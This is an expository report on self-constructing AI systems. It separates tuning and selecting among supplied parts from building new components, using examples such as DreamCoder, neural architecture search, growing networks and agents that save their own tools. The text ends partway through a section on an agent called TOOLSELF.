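# Self-constructing AI systems: whether they build new components or choose among existing ones

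## The parts of an AI system and the ways it can change them

A self-constructing AI system makes new working parts and builds them into itself or into the system that replaces it. Researchers have worked on the idea since at least the 1980s. It now matters in practice because programs built around large language models routinely write code, and some of that code becomes part of the program that wrote it. Many systems that seem to build themselves only adjust settings or rearrange parts that people gave them.

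A *component* is a part of an AI system with its own function and interface. The interface is a defined way for other parts to give it input and receive its output. The *inventory* is the set of components and operations available to the system before the run being judged. *Configuration* means setting values, choosing parts or arranging parts, all from options fixed in advance. *Construction* means producing a component that was not in the inventory and can then serve as a part. In *self-construction*, a system constructs a component that becomes part of that system or its successor.

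### What an agent is made of

Most of the systems this report covers are agents, programs in which a model pursues a goal by taking actions such as opening files or running commands. For example, an archive might use an agent to take in data files from old laboratory instruments. The agent is built around a foundation model, a large pretrained network that turns text into text and by itself retains nothing between calls. The ordinary program around the model is the scaffold. It holds the prompts that describe what the archive wants, the tools the model can call (one shows the raw bytes of a file, another runs a program), a memory of notes on earlier files, and the control flow, a loop that passes the model's requests to the tools and the results back to the model.

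*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this breakdown by representing an agent at time *t* as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the foundation model's numerical parameters and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Outside the pair is the execution state *X*, which includes the conversation so far, half-finished plans and anything else that disappears when the task ends. An agent that works out how to read a strange file and then forgets has changed only *X*. The survey uses the word self-improvement only for changes to θ or Σ that outlast the task and result from the agent's own activity.

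Another part, the evaluator, is the test or score that determines whether a proposed component stays. At the archive, it might compare the number of records a parser returns with the number in the file's header. People usually supply the evaluator, and the results depend a good deal on it. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues recall a criticism from 1987 that its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

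Components exist at several depths. A tool is the easiest to see, since the model calls it by name and gets a result. A program module is part of the scaffold's own code, such as the routine that selects which old notes go into the prompt. A network layer is a block of computation inside the model that takes in one array of numbers and puts out another. A learning rule takes errors or rewards and returns changes to the parameters. Work on changing the two deeper kinds is decades old. Ren and colleagues cite 1991 work by Bengio and co-workers, which made the learning rule itself learnable, and NEAT, a 2002 method that grew the wiring of small networks and kept what performed well. Ordinary training changes the numbers inside existing layers, so by the definitions above it counts as configuration, however much the agent gains from it.

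### Four ways to read an unfamiliar file

Suppose the archive's agent starts with four parsers, programs that turn a file into usable records. They handle delimited text, JSON, XML and ZIP archives. Then a file arrives in a format the agent has not encountered.

If the file is a text table that uses semicolons where the parser expects commas, the agent tunes a value by changing the delimiter setting, and the parser can then extract the records.

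Another file has no extension, so the agent looks at the first few bytes and recognises an XML tag. It then picks the XML parser from the parts it already has and hands the file to it.

Another file is a ZIP archive containing an XML document. Neither parser can extract the readings alone, so the agent runs the ZIP parser and passes its output to the XML parser. The agent gains a new ability by combining parsers that already existed.

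The last file is binary. It has a short header followed by records of varying length, with each reading stored as the difference from the one before. No supplied parser or chain of parsers can read it. The agent studies the bytes, guesses at the layout and writes a parser. The evaluator rejects two versions because the record counts don't match, then accepts a third. The agent saves that version in its tool library with a name and a description of its input and output. A month later, a second file arrives from the same instrument, and the agent calls the new parser just as it would call the XML one.

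Only the binary file led to construction. This was self-construction because the agent both wrote a parser and saved it to its own set of tools. If it had deleted the parser after use, the archive would have its data, but the agent would not have changed. Difficulty does not affect the classification, because finding the right chain among hundreds can take more skill than writing a ten-line parser.

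### The Washington stages

*Self-Defining Systems* (Anderson, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a white paper by a University of Washington group, proposes a similar ladder for a different kind of software, data-centre infrastructure. The ladder has five phases through which AI agents might take over the design and running of whole systems. The paper's worked example is an LLM inference runtime, the software that runs a language model on graphics processors. The runtime divides up memory, groups requests into batches and caches intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. The table compares this example with the archive's agent.

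| Stage | What the agent does to the LLM runtime | The same stage at the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Self-configuring | Adjusts batch sizes, cache parameters and memory pools | Changes the delimiter setting |
| Self-assembling | Selects schedulers, caches and kernels from a library, then connects and tunes them | Picks the XML parser, or chains the ZIP and XML parsers |
| Self-creating | Proposes a new component, such as a cache that blends two kinds of reuse, writes the code and benchmarks it | Writes the binary parser and keeps it |
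| Self-designing | Works from a specification to a model of the whole system, with its components, dependencies and data flows | Would plan an entire intake system from a description of the archive's needs |
| Self-managing | Learns which prompts, scaffolds and feedback speed up its own design work | Would change how it goes about writing parsers |

The boundary between configuration and construction is between the second and third rows. The names can be confusing, because "self-configuring" covers only tuning values, while "configuration" as used above also includes all self-assembling.

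A higher stage doesn't guarantee more construction either. The measures that Anderson and colleagues suggest for self-designing concern how faithfully and completely the agent describes a system, so an agent could score well with a design made entirely of off-the-shelf modules. For self-creating, they propose measuring the novelty and diversity of designs that pass validation, and the improvement over earlier versions. We therefore can't tell what a system did at stage three just from knowing that it reached stage four or five.

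The five phases are a roadmap, and the results in the white paper cover part of it. In the case study, people set the goals, divided the system into modules and designed the evaluation, while coding agents did most of the implementation and optimisation. One of the resulting runtimes produced about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 1,760 for nano-vLLM, the small, fast runtime that the researchers had told the agent to match. The agent reached that speed by implementing techniques that engineers already knew. It then tried several more, but the runtime's speed levelled off without passing nano-vLLM's, and the agent did not propose a fundamentally different design.

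That plateau bears on originality, but it does not settle whether the agent constructed anything, because a module can be new to a system even if people in the field already know how to build it. The archive's binary parser, for example, is probably familiar to whoever built the instrument. The runtime does not count as *self*-construction because the agent produced it but it never became part of the agent. A document the agent wrote, listing "key solutions" from its past deployment failures, comes closer. When the agent used this document, deployment on fresh machines fell from about 90 minutes of debugging with a human involved to about 6 minutes with no human involved.

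Later slides from the group, *Self-defining systems* (Mahajan, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), describe an operator agent that deploys distributed applications and keeps them healthy. The agent creates and updates its own operational code and memory, including detectors that flag unhealthy states and playbooks of diagnostic procedures. According to the University of Washington's *Research Agenda*, its knowledge base persists between sessions. Because the agent makes these parts for its own later use, it is much closer to the archive's fourth case than the runtime was. The slides also present VibeServe, a specialised serving system that matches two leading runtimes on common workloads, so the plateau of December 2025 is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Mahajan and colleagues answer "Yes (likely)" to the question of whether agents can design, develop and operate systems end to end.

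### Thórisson's case against building by hand

The Washington group wants self-building systems because it considers human engineers too slow. Thórisson (2009) had argued earlier, in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, that human engineers could not build general intelligence at any speed. He gave the name "constructionist" to the usual practice of splitting intelligence into small problems, solving each with a hand-written module and hoping to join the modules later, and he thought the joining would fail.

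His reasons came from systems he had helped to build. One gave Honda's ASIMO robot the skills to play board games with children. Another was an artificial radio host that learned, during conversation, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Both worked, and both consisted of many fairly small modules that exchanged messages through shared boards. But a programmer had prescribed each module's inputs and outputs, and the module could not alter them to any significant extent. The radio host could learn when to speak, but it had no way to develop a new faculty.

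Thórisson then argued that some abilities cannot belong to a single module. His main example was attention, which must reach into every part of the system because a mind has to be able to direct its resources to anything it perceives, remembers or is thinking about. The same is true of analogy and system-wide learning. A programmer who adds such a function to a finished set of closed modules has to rework all of them, and unforeseen interactions between modules multiply as the system grows. Thórisson had spent a decade on a method for building large systems of this sort, but he judged its advantage over standard practice to be linear at best and believed the task called for exponentially larger systems. He concluded that designers should stop drawing up the architecture from the top down and turn to systems that generate their own code and organise their own growth, an approach he called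 constructivist AI. He also wanted the building blocks to be very small and open to inspection, since a system cannot rearrange parts it cannot understand.

*A New Constructivist AI* (Thórisson, 2012) restated the case and added that no architecture had yet combined system-wide attention, analogy-making and learning. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, Thórisson said he had first tried to extend his old method, but gave up when he found that any method that relies on the designer to build the system by hand had the same defect. He wanted a machine that could leave the laboratory and learn tasks its designer had not anticipated.

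The 2009 paper relies on two of the author's own systems, which he concedes in a footnote is a weakness, and it presents its central claim, that general intelligence cannot be reached by hand methods, as a working assumption. It also leaves little room for the foundation models that came later. People chose the architecture of these models, but the abilities came from training rather than being written module by module. The result is a large, opaque component of the sort he warned against, yet one such component now serves an agent for language, planning and tool use. This makes the strong claim, that only self-constructed architectures can integrate such functions, look doubtful. A narrower claim survives: a system whose parts and connections stay as the programmer left them can adapt only within the range those parts allow. The archive's agent, for example, would reach that limit at its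 first binary file.

### What can be listed in advance

The limit also makes it possible to test the agent's options in advance. If each of the archive's four parsers has six possible settings, there are 24 ways to use one parser and 576 ways to chain two, or 600 in all. An archivist could run all 600 on sample files and know, before the agent starts work, which of those files its parsers can read. In *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) state the general principle that a system's basic actions at any moment form a finite set, and that one can in principle list and evaluate every program made from them.

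Once an agent may write its own parsers, its options could be listed only in principle, because they include every text that works as a program. There are more than 10 to the power of 1,977 strings of 1,000 printable characters, and a parser can be longer than that. Even a complete list would not help much, because it is not always possible to tell from a program's text what it will do. The same paper distinguishes systems that only combine their given actions from those that also create new ones. An agent that adds each finished parser to its tools also expands the set it can choose from.

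Even the short list of 600 describes only the parts. How the foundation model will use them is harder to predict, and counting parsers doesn't measure it.

This difference mattered less when systems rarely built new components. Earlier self-modifying systems had to search through low-level code or raw network weights, where nearly every change is useless. Ren and colleagues argue that foundation models shrink that search drastically because they let a system reason about its own modification in ordinary language. A system can now write a new parser in a few minutes. Approval of the archive's agent based on its 600 combinations doesn't cover the parser it wrote afterwards, so that parser needs its own check. In their own field, Anderson and colleagues expect people to review what the agents produce at every step from architecture to code until the technology matures, and perhaps to edit it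 before anything goes into service.

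## Where selecting ends and constructing begins

Suppose the archive's agent wrote its binary parser in Python. Every Python instruction in the parser existed before the run began, so a sceptic could say the agent only arranged supplied parts, as it did when it chained the ZIP parser to the XML parser. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what counts as a part.

### Levels of self-programming

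Thórisson and colleagues call the finite set of a system's basic actions, or primitives, *A*. In self-programming, the designers supply the principles for making programs, and the system works out the details from experience as it runs. At level one, a system makes programs only from the actions in *A*. At level two, it also generates new primitives, which enlarge *A*. At level three, it can change the principles for making both programs and primitives, and may replace programs that its designers gave it.

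The archive's agent was at level one when it chained two parsers and at level two when it added a parser to its tools. It would reach level three if it revised its own procedure for writing parsers, for example by making itself write the tests first. The delimiter change isn't on the scale, because Thórisson and colleagues exclude learning that only adjusts the parameters of an existing program. Even a level-three system has a fixed part, because some program has to carry out the changes. Another program could change that one, but the regress stops somewhere.

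These verdicts assume that the actions in *A* are the agent's tools. But one can describe the same computer at several levels, which Thórisson and colleagues call virtual machines, and *A* is different at each level. A whole program at one level may be a single action at the level above.

| Level of description | What counts as an action | What the agent did when it wrote the parser |
|---|---|---|
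| Processor | A machine instruction | Arranged existing instructions (level one) |
| Python | A statement or built-in function | Arranged existing statements (level one) |
| Tool set | A tool the model can call | Added a fifth parser (level two) |

So "did it add a primitive?" has no answer until someone names the level. A developer can abuse this by picking a flattering level after the run, and a sceptic can abuse it by falling back on the processor level, where no parser ever adds an instruction. A fair rule is to use the level at which the system picks its next step. The archive's agent works on a file by calling tools by name, so its level is the tool set. For a system that assembles neural networks from layers, the level would be the layers. The judge should write down the level before the run starts.

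### Novelty relative to a model

Researchers in artificial life, who simulate living and evolving systems, ran into the same dependence on description. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) try to specify what a simulation would need to keep producing new things, as biological evolution seems to. They start with a model of the system, which lists its types of entity and how they relate, and a meta-model, which is the vocabulary for writing such models.

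Variation changes the value of something the model already includes, such as the size of a finch's beak. Innovation changes the model itself, as when a new species enters an ecosystem. Emergence changes the meta-model, because describing the novelty requires a concept that the vocabulary lacked. The first multicellular organism in a world of single cells would be emergence, but the second would be only an innovation, because the concept would already exist. Banzhaf and colleagues count a system as open-ended only if it can keep producing innovation or emergence.

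Suppose a model of the archive's agent lists its four parsers, their settings and the permitted chains. A new delimiter or a new chain is variation, while the binary parser is an innovation because it adds an entry to the list. If the agent later wrote a program that generates a parser from a description of a file format, that would be emergence if the model's vocabulary included tools and files but not tools that make tools, because describing the program would require a new concept.

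The two schemes disagree about genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs through mutation and recombination. Banzhaf and colleagues say it produces regular innovation, since the programs can grow and the space of possible variations grows with them. Thórisson and colleagues keep a program that evolution assembles from the given actions at level one, however long it gets. Their classification is better for judging whether a system builds new components, because a longer program is not yet a part that anything else can use, although it could become one if the system lets later programs call it.

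Banzhaf and colleagues also show that the size of a search space does not determine whether a system selects or constructs. A standard genetic algorithm, which varies a bit string of fixed length, produces only variation. This holds even though, for longer strings, the possibilities soon outnumber the elementary particles in the universe, and some of the solutions surprise users.

A drawback of the scheme is that something can count as new only because an observer notices it. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. An observer first notices small repeating patterns, which Banzhaf and colleagues class as emergence, and then patterns that travel across the grid, called gliders, which they class as innovation. People can also position gliders so that their collisions carry out general computation, which is emergence again. The simulation's code stays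 the same throughout and has no way to call a glider as a component, so the glider is new only to the observer. Banzhaf and colleagues also describe a simulator that could recognise a pattern and write new code to capture it, which would give the system a new part it can use.

### Does a language already contain its programs?

The sceptic can now argue more strongly that writing a program is a form of selecting. Every Python program is a finite string of characters, so in principle one can list all such strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. That list includes every possible parser, and people fixed it when they designed Python. An agent that writes a parser therefore ends up with one entry from a list, as does an agent that chooses among 600 combinations, and the only difference is that the parser comes from a longer list.

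The agent cannot add to the longer list either. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate this with Python: writing code in Python never lets the language express something it could not express before. No other language would add expressive power, because Python is Turing-universal, which means that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any computer can. On this view, what is called construction is a search through a very large, fixed set of possibilities.

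The objection is right about expressive power. An agent that writes Python doesn't extend what Python can express, and a developer who claims otherwise has claimed too much. But the objection's comparison between the two lists is weak. To take an entry from a list, the agent has to specify its number. On the list of 600 parsers, that takes a little over 9 bits, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. So few are enough because somebody else has already written the parsers. On the list of all strings, the number of a 1,000-character program takes about 6,570 bits, as many as it takes to spell out the program from 95 printable characters, so specifying the number amounts to writing the program.

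The objection also applies to far more than AI. A keyboard can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, so by the same reasoning Tolkien selected his novel. Even if we describe writing that way, we still need a name for the difference between what Tolkien did and what a reader does when taking the book off a shelf.

The objection does succeed against restricted languages. If the archive gave its agent a small language in which the only valid programs were chains of one or two parsers, the agent would in effect be choosing from a menu of 600 programs. If the archive allowed chains of up to ten, there would be about 66 trillion programs, but still none that could read the binary file.

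### Fodor's circle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument about people. He concluded in 1975 that nobody can learn a language more powerful than one they already know, and by 2008 that the idea of learning a concept is confused. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the later version step by step. To learn a concept by testing hypotheses, a person has to consider a hypothesis about the things that fall under it. To consider that hypothesis, they must already be able to think about those things, which requires having the concept. The person therefore had the concept before learning it, and can learn from the evidence only where it applies.

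If this carries over to machines, an agent must in some sense already have every parser it tests, and the evaluator only determines which one it keeps. A post on the Faculty of Language blog, *fodor on concepts* (2013), defends the core of the argument in terms that easily apply to machines. Induction needs a space of hypotheses to work on, so it cannot enlarge that space. This is right for systems that score the entries of a fixed menu, because changing the scores doesn't add entries. Rule and Piantadosi extend the point to neural networks, where training changes the weights within a range of possible values that existed from the start.

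In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014), the psychologist Susan Carey rejects Fodor's premises that all learning is hypothesis testing and that new concepts can only be logical combinations of old ones. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid that food from then on, without comparing hypotheses. Carey concedes that most representations acquired this way are not concepts. Rule and Piantadosi have a similar doubt about another of her examples, the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that learns to navigate by watching the night sky. The bird may only be tuning a representation it was born with, which in an AI system would be configuration.

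Carey's more useful reply concerns the philosopher Georges Rey's distinction between concepts that a person *possesses*, because they could become available some day, and concepts that are *manifest*, or available for thought now. She accepts the distinction but finds possession in this sense empty. By that standard, every infant possesses the concept of a quark, and even the firmest opponent of innate ideas could agree, so there is only a real dispute about manifest concepts. Similarly, an agent with Python "possesses" every parser, but it can read a file only with a parser it has written.

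Rey had drawn the distinction while criticising Carey's best-known case, her earlier account of how children learn numbers. On that account, children first memorise the counting words as placeholders with almost no meaning, then tie the first few to small sets of objects, and finally generalise to the rest. Rey objected that such learning may raise a child's working expressive power but does not change what the child's system of concepts could express in principle. Rey's concession about working expressive power is enough for judging AI systems, because the question is what the system can now do.

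Deigan grants for the sake of argument that concept learning has to be hypothesis testing, but rejects Fodor's inference that someone who did consider a hypothesis must have been able to. A person who draws ball number 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 had no ability to draw that ball. Many cognitive scientists think that people generate hypotheses by random sampling. If so, a learner can hit on a hypothesis by luck and acquire the concept by confirming it. Language models usually sample their output too. If one draft in a thousand is a working parser, the agent could not have produced that parser on demand, but once it has saved the draft, it can use it every time. As Rule and Piantadosi note, this reply depends on chance, so it does not help with a search that proceeds in a fixed order.

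Rule and Piantadosi add two replies of their own. The first is that a part can be primitive at one level and composite at the level below. A text character, for example, is made of bits, not smaller characters. Likewise, a parser need not contain other parsers. Thórisson and colleagues described the same relativity with their virtual machines. The second reply concerns limited resources. A mind that can hold only five symbols at once cannot form a thought that takes six. If it first packs three symbols into one named chunk and three into another, the same thought takes only two. In theory, this makes nothing new expressible, but it gives a real mind a thought it could not have had before. Fodor granted much the same point in 1975 but set it aside by considering minds with unlimited resources, which no agent has.

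Fodor's 1981 position left more room for construction than his final one. He allowed then that a complex concept might at first exist only as a hypothesis being tested, unavailable to the rest of the mind, and become generally available once the evidence had confirmed it. He was willing to call that learning. The archive's agent fits this description closely, since its drafts could not serve as tools until one passed the evaluator.

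Testing alone never creates a component, so whether a system constructs or selects depends on how it proposes candidates. If the proposing step can only fill in choices that a designer has laid out, the system is selecting, no matter how sophisticated its evaluator is.

### Counting the bits

One can estimate how much a system had to supply. Rule and Piantadosi propose a measure for human concepts. *T(c)* is the total information, in bits, needed to specify a concept *c*, and *R(c)* is the part that a learner must still take in from outside to form it. Possession of the concept is then a matter of degree, measured by *T(c)* − *R(c)*.

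They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce *The Hobbit*, whose text they put at about 587,000 bits. The programs differ in the buttons they offer beside the keyboard.

| Buttons | Bits the user must supply | Share of the text already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 587,000 | Almost none |
| One per sentence, unlabelled | About 52,400 | 91% |
| One per chapter, unlabelled | About 57 | Over 99.9% |
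| One for the whole book | The decision to press it | Nearly all |

With 19 chapter buttons, the user has to find the right order among 19! possibilities, which takes about 57 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 19!). For the 4,850 sentence buttons, Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits and a share of 94%, but they seem to have used a natural logarithm. The table has the corrected figure in bits. The correction doesn't affect their point that all four programs can express the same texts but differ enormously in how much of this one they contain.

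Picking one design from a menu of 108,000, a realistic size for a menu of supplied parts, takes an AI system log2(108,000), or about 16.7 bits. The menu already contains the rest of the information about the design. The corresponding figure for a new program is its description length given the inventory of supplied parts. This is the length of the shortest instructions that would produce the program if they could call any supplied part without defining it. A parser of 60 tokens, with about 100 possibilities for each token, takes up to 400 bits.

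The words "given the inventory" matter because without them a slightly altered copy could count as a new component. If an agent saves a copy of the supplied XML parser under a new name and changes one of its six settings, the file may also run to 60 tokens. But someone who has the inventory can specify that file in under 5 bits, by naming one of four parsers and one of six settings.

No program can compute the shortest description in general, so in practice the bit count is an upper bound, and the choice of language shifts it by a constant that can matter for small components. Random characters score very high and parse nothing, so the count means little for a component that has not passed an evaluator. The count also doesn't distinguish a menu from a language. Choosing from a menu with 10 to the power of 18 entries takes about 60 bits, the same as writing a nine-token program. The count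 measures how much somebody had to specify, but the judge still has to find out whether they chose from a menu or wrote in a language. It also doesn't show whether the agent worked out the specification or its model had absorbed it from training data.

### When a part pays for itself

A component that is never reused is of little interest, however many bits went into it. DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a system that writes programs, uses a numerical rule to decide which pieces of code to keep. It learns in cycles, each starting with a "wake" phase in which it searches for short programs that solve a set of tasks. In the first of two "sleep" phases, it rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for fragments they share and adds some of these fragments to its library as named functions. In the second, it trains a neural network on past solutions and on random programs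 built from the library, to predict which library functions a new task will need.

DreamCoder chooses its library by compression, searching for the smallest combined length of the library and all its solutions, rewritten with that library. A new function makes the library longer and the programs that call it shorter. If its definition has length *L* and each use saves *s*, then *n* uses reduce the total length when *ns* is greater than *L*.

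Suppose a checksum routine takes 60 tokens to define, including cases that no single job needs. A one-off version inside a script takes 31 tokens and a call to the routine takes 6, so each use saves 25. Two uses save 50 tokens, which is less than the cost of the definition. The third brings the saving to 75, and the routine has paid for itself with 15 tokens to spare. (DreamCoder measures length in bits derived from probabilities, but the principle is the same.)

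Shorter programs are also easier to find. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder a basic language for handling lists and 109 training tasks, and it built a library of about 20 functions. It first made a function that filters a list, then used that to build one that finds the largest element, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th largest. With this last function it could sort a list in five calls, by finding the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. It found the sorting program in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original language takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

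New functions can make the search easier because its difficulty grows roughly as the number of options at each step raised to the power of the number of steps. With 20 options and 32 steps, there are about 4 × 10⁴¹ programs. If new functions double the options to 40 but cut the steps to five, there are about 100 million. The claim that the language contained the sorting program all along is true, but DreamCoder could not in practice have found it without the new functions.

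To test whether the library explained the system's success, Ellis and colleagues ran versions without the library-building phase, versions without the neural network, and versions that stored every solution whole instead of looking for shared fragments. The complete system solved the most unseen tasks in every domain. In drawing pictures and building block towers, it solved nearly all of them, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The versions that stored whole solutions are the most informative comparison because they also had a growing library. Their lower scores show that finding fragments worth sharing helps more than just saving past solutions.

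In another run, DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few operations from 1959 Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming exercises after about five days on 64 processors, rebuilding standard functions such as `map`, which applies an operation to every element of a list. DreamCoder's inventory had lacked these functions, although programmers have known them for decades. People still supplied the exercises, the starting language and the compression rule.

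Compression is a poor test for parts that a system rarely needs. If the archive receives only two files from the old instrument, the binary parser may add more length than it saves, even though it's the only way to read them.

### A criterion

A judge can say that a system has constructed a component when three conditions hold.

1. The judge named a level of description before the run, normally the one at which the system picks its next step, and the component works as a single part at that level.
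2. The component was not in the inventory at that level, and no combination of the supplied settings, parts and permitted connections yields it. If the inventory includes a general programming language, the language counts as an operation. The programs that someone could write in it do not count as components.
3. The system can call the component again through its interface. One successful call on an input that played no part in making it is enough to show this.

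The binary parser meets all three criteria. The chain of ZIP and XML parsers fails the second, even if the agent saves it under a new name, because it was among the 600 combinations from the start. A parser that the agent deletes after use fails the third. DreamCoder's function for the *n*th largest element meets the criteria within DreamCoder's library, where later programs call it as one unit, but in the original language it is only an arrangement of existing parts.

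The second condition has no sharp boundary. Designers can move gradually from a menu of two-parser chains to a general language by allowing longer chains, then conditions, then loops, then new function definitions. The last step brings a system close to an ordinary programming language, but there is no single point along the way where selecting stops. Newness is also a matter of degree. An agent that copies the XML parser and rewrites a third of it has done more than change a setting but less than write a parser from scratch. The third condition sets only a minimum, and a routine that has saved many times the work of building it is a stronger case than one with a single successful call. In cases like these, the judge should report the level, the estimated bits and the number of uses alongside any verdict.

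## Systems that search a fixed menu of parts

A system that can only choose from a fixed menu of parts may still find designs that outperform the ones experts picked, because it can try far more combinations than a person would. It can also install the best design in itself while it runs, and people can easily mistake such results for building new components.

### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure. People define a search space of possible designs. A search method chooses which design to try next, and an evaluator scores it, usually by training and testing it.

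NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark for image classification, has a search space small enough to list in full. Its networks consist of many copies of one small block, called a cell, stacked in a fixed order. A cell has four nodes, each holding an array of numbers, with an arrow from each node to every later one, six in all. Each arrow applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, which computes each output value from a small patch of neighbouring values; a 1×1 convolution, which uses one position at a time; averaging over a patch; passing the array on unchanged; or blocking it. Six arrows with five choices each give 5⁶, or 15,625, possible cells.

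A search might start with a random cell. The program builds the network, trains it on labelled pictures and measures its accuracy on pictures it held back. Then the search method generates another cell, and the process repeats until the computing time runs out and the program returns the best cell it has found. An evolutionary method changes one arrow in a good cell, say from averaging to a 3×3 convolution, and keeps the change if accuracy rises. A reinforcement-learning method trains a second network, the controller, to generate cells that score well. DARTS, a widely used method, runs all the candidate operations on every arrow at once, gives each an adjustable weight, then keeps the operations with the largest weights.

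Researchers have already trained every cell in NAS-Bench-201, and *Neural Architecture Search using Progressive Evolution* (2022) charts the true accuracy of each one. Any cell a search returns was in that set before the search began, and identifying it takes about 14 bits.

The same procedure works on agents. *Building LLM Agent Systems the Deep Learning Way* (2026) describes a search over settings such as the maximum length of each model reply and the number of items to retrieve. Optuna, an off-the-shelf optimiser, ran 120 trials on 30% of a dataset, leaving 70% for testing. The agent system improved over the trials, but people had chosen every setting and its range.

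### What random search revealed

In 2019 and 2020, several researchers tested how much the elaborate search methods contributed. As a control, they drew designs at random from the same space, evaluated them in the same way and kept the best.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran this control on a language benchmark and an image benchmark. Random search with early stopping, which drops weak candidates before their training finishes, did at least as well as ENAS, then a leading method, on both benchmarks. A second version, which shared trained weights among candidates, set a new record for NAS on the language benchmark.

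This is less surprising given that the best of *k* random draws will on average fall in the top 100/*k* percent of the space, as *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, points out. A hundred draws from NAS-Bench-201 should turn up one of the best 156 or so cells. If the designers filled the space with strong candidates, a cell in the top 1% may be nearly as good as the best one. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) adds that performance usually depends on only a few of the settings, so random draws cover the settings that matter quite quickly.

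*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends a second control, random *sampling*, which draws one design and returns it without trying any others. If that design does well, its performance is due to the choice of search space and training procedure, not the search method. *Neural Architecture Search in operational context* (2021), a study of remote-sensing images, came close to this result when it kept the wiring of the cells but drew the operation at each node at random. After training, these random cells could perform about as well as the ones DARTS had found.

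Random search does not always do so well. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports a test on NASBench-101, an earlier benchmark. Random search reached an average accuracy of 93.66% even after training 2,000 designs, while the best design in the space reached 94.18%. Closing that gap of half a percentage point would remove about 8% of the remaining errors. The 2023 survey also cites work in which random search did poorly in large spaces. How much a search method improves on random search therefore depends on the space, and a developer can't know the improvement without running random search as a control.

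Even a method that easily beats random search only finds the design, because people wrote the convolution and averaging operations and fixed the rules for connecting them. A developer could also give that work to an AI system. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model builds the search space and a conventional search then explores it. The second step is still selection, so anyone assessing whether the system builds new components would have to examine how the model built the space.

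One way to recognise a fixed menu is to check whether the possible designs can be counted in advance. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) compares a random search with an agent that could edit the network's training code. The random search chose among 6 depths, 13 widths, 7 attention head counts, 4 activation functions and 2 kinds of attention, which gives at most 4,368 designs. The agent's possible designs can't be counted this way, because it could write code for structures that nobody had listed.

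### Networks that grow

Counting also fails for networks that add units as they learn, because nobody fixes their final size in advance. Cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere introduced in 1990, starts with inputs wired directly to outputs and trains those connections until the error stops falling. It then creates several candidate units that each receive all the inputs, and adjusts their incoming weights so that each unit's output follows the network's remaining error as closely as possible. It installs the best candidate, freezes that unit's incoming weights and retrains the connections to the outputs. The next unit receives all the inputs plus the output of the first, and the process continues until the error is low enough.

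NEAT, the 2002 method, evolves a population of networks that begin with no units between input and output. One kind of mutation adds a connection between two existing units. Another splits a connection and puts a new unit in the middle. NEAT numbers each structural change as it arises so it can line up the matching parts of two networks when it combines them. It also makes each network compete mainly with similar ones, because a new unit usually hurts performance until evolution has adjusted its weights.

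The parts these networks gain are all of one kind. Each added unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a function the designer chose. Only the weights and connections differ from unit to unit. It's as if the archive's agent started a second copy of the XML parser with different settings.

A frozen unit in cascade-correlation fails the second condition of the criterion, because a supplied unit type with particular weights and a permitted set of connections is enough to produce it. It does look like a new part with an interface, since it has learned to detect something and later units use its output. It therefore meets the third condition, that the system can call the component again. There are infinitely many possible networks, but a short rule written by people generates all of them.

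### Swapping blocks in a running program

Ordinary software can rearrange itself too. Dana is a programming language designed for safely replacing parts of a running program. Each building block declares the interface it provides and the interfaces it needs from others. A separate program, the meta-composer, starts from the main block and finds every block that could provide each interface that block needs. It repeats this for the blocks it finds until it has listed every complete version of the system.

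Dana's designers tried this on a web server. They wrote versions of its request-handling code with and without caching and compression, along with several cache policies and compression algorithms. The meta-composer found 42 ways to assemble the server. A learning algorithm then tried some of them on live requests, timed the responses and used the results to estimate how similar versions would perform. For the same workload, it chose different versions for data-centre machines and for the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

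The server changed its own running code without anyone telling it which version to use. By this report's definitions, it still only configured itself, because engineers had written every block and the list of 42 was complete before the learning started.

The same researchers have also tried to add blocks automatically. They record the calls that a live system makes to a block, such as a hash function, which turns data into short codes for quick lookup. Another program then mutates the block's source code, inserts new lines, and replays the recorded calls to see whether the new version performs better. Successful variants go into the pool. A hash function made this way may well count as constructed, since it was not among the supplied blocks. But the meta-composer installs it the same way it installs a block written by an engineer, so an observer can't tell from the swap where the block came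 from.

### An agent that changes its own setup

*TOOLSELF* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconfigures itself during a task. Its configuration has five parts: the current sub-goal, a strategy, a toolbox, the knowledge it needs for the current stage, and a rule for managing its conversation history.

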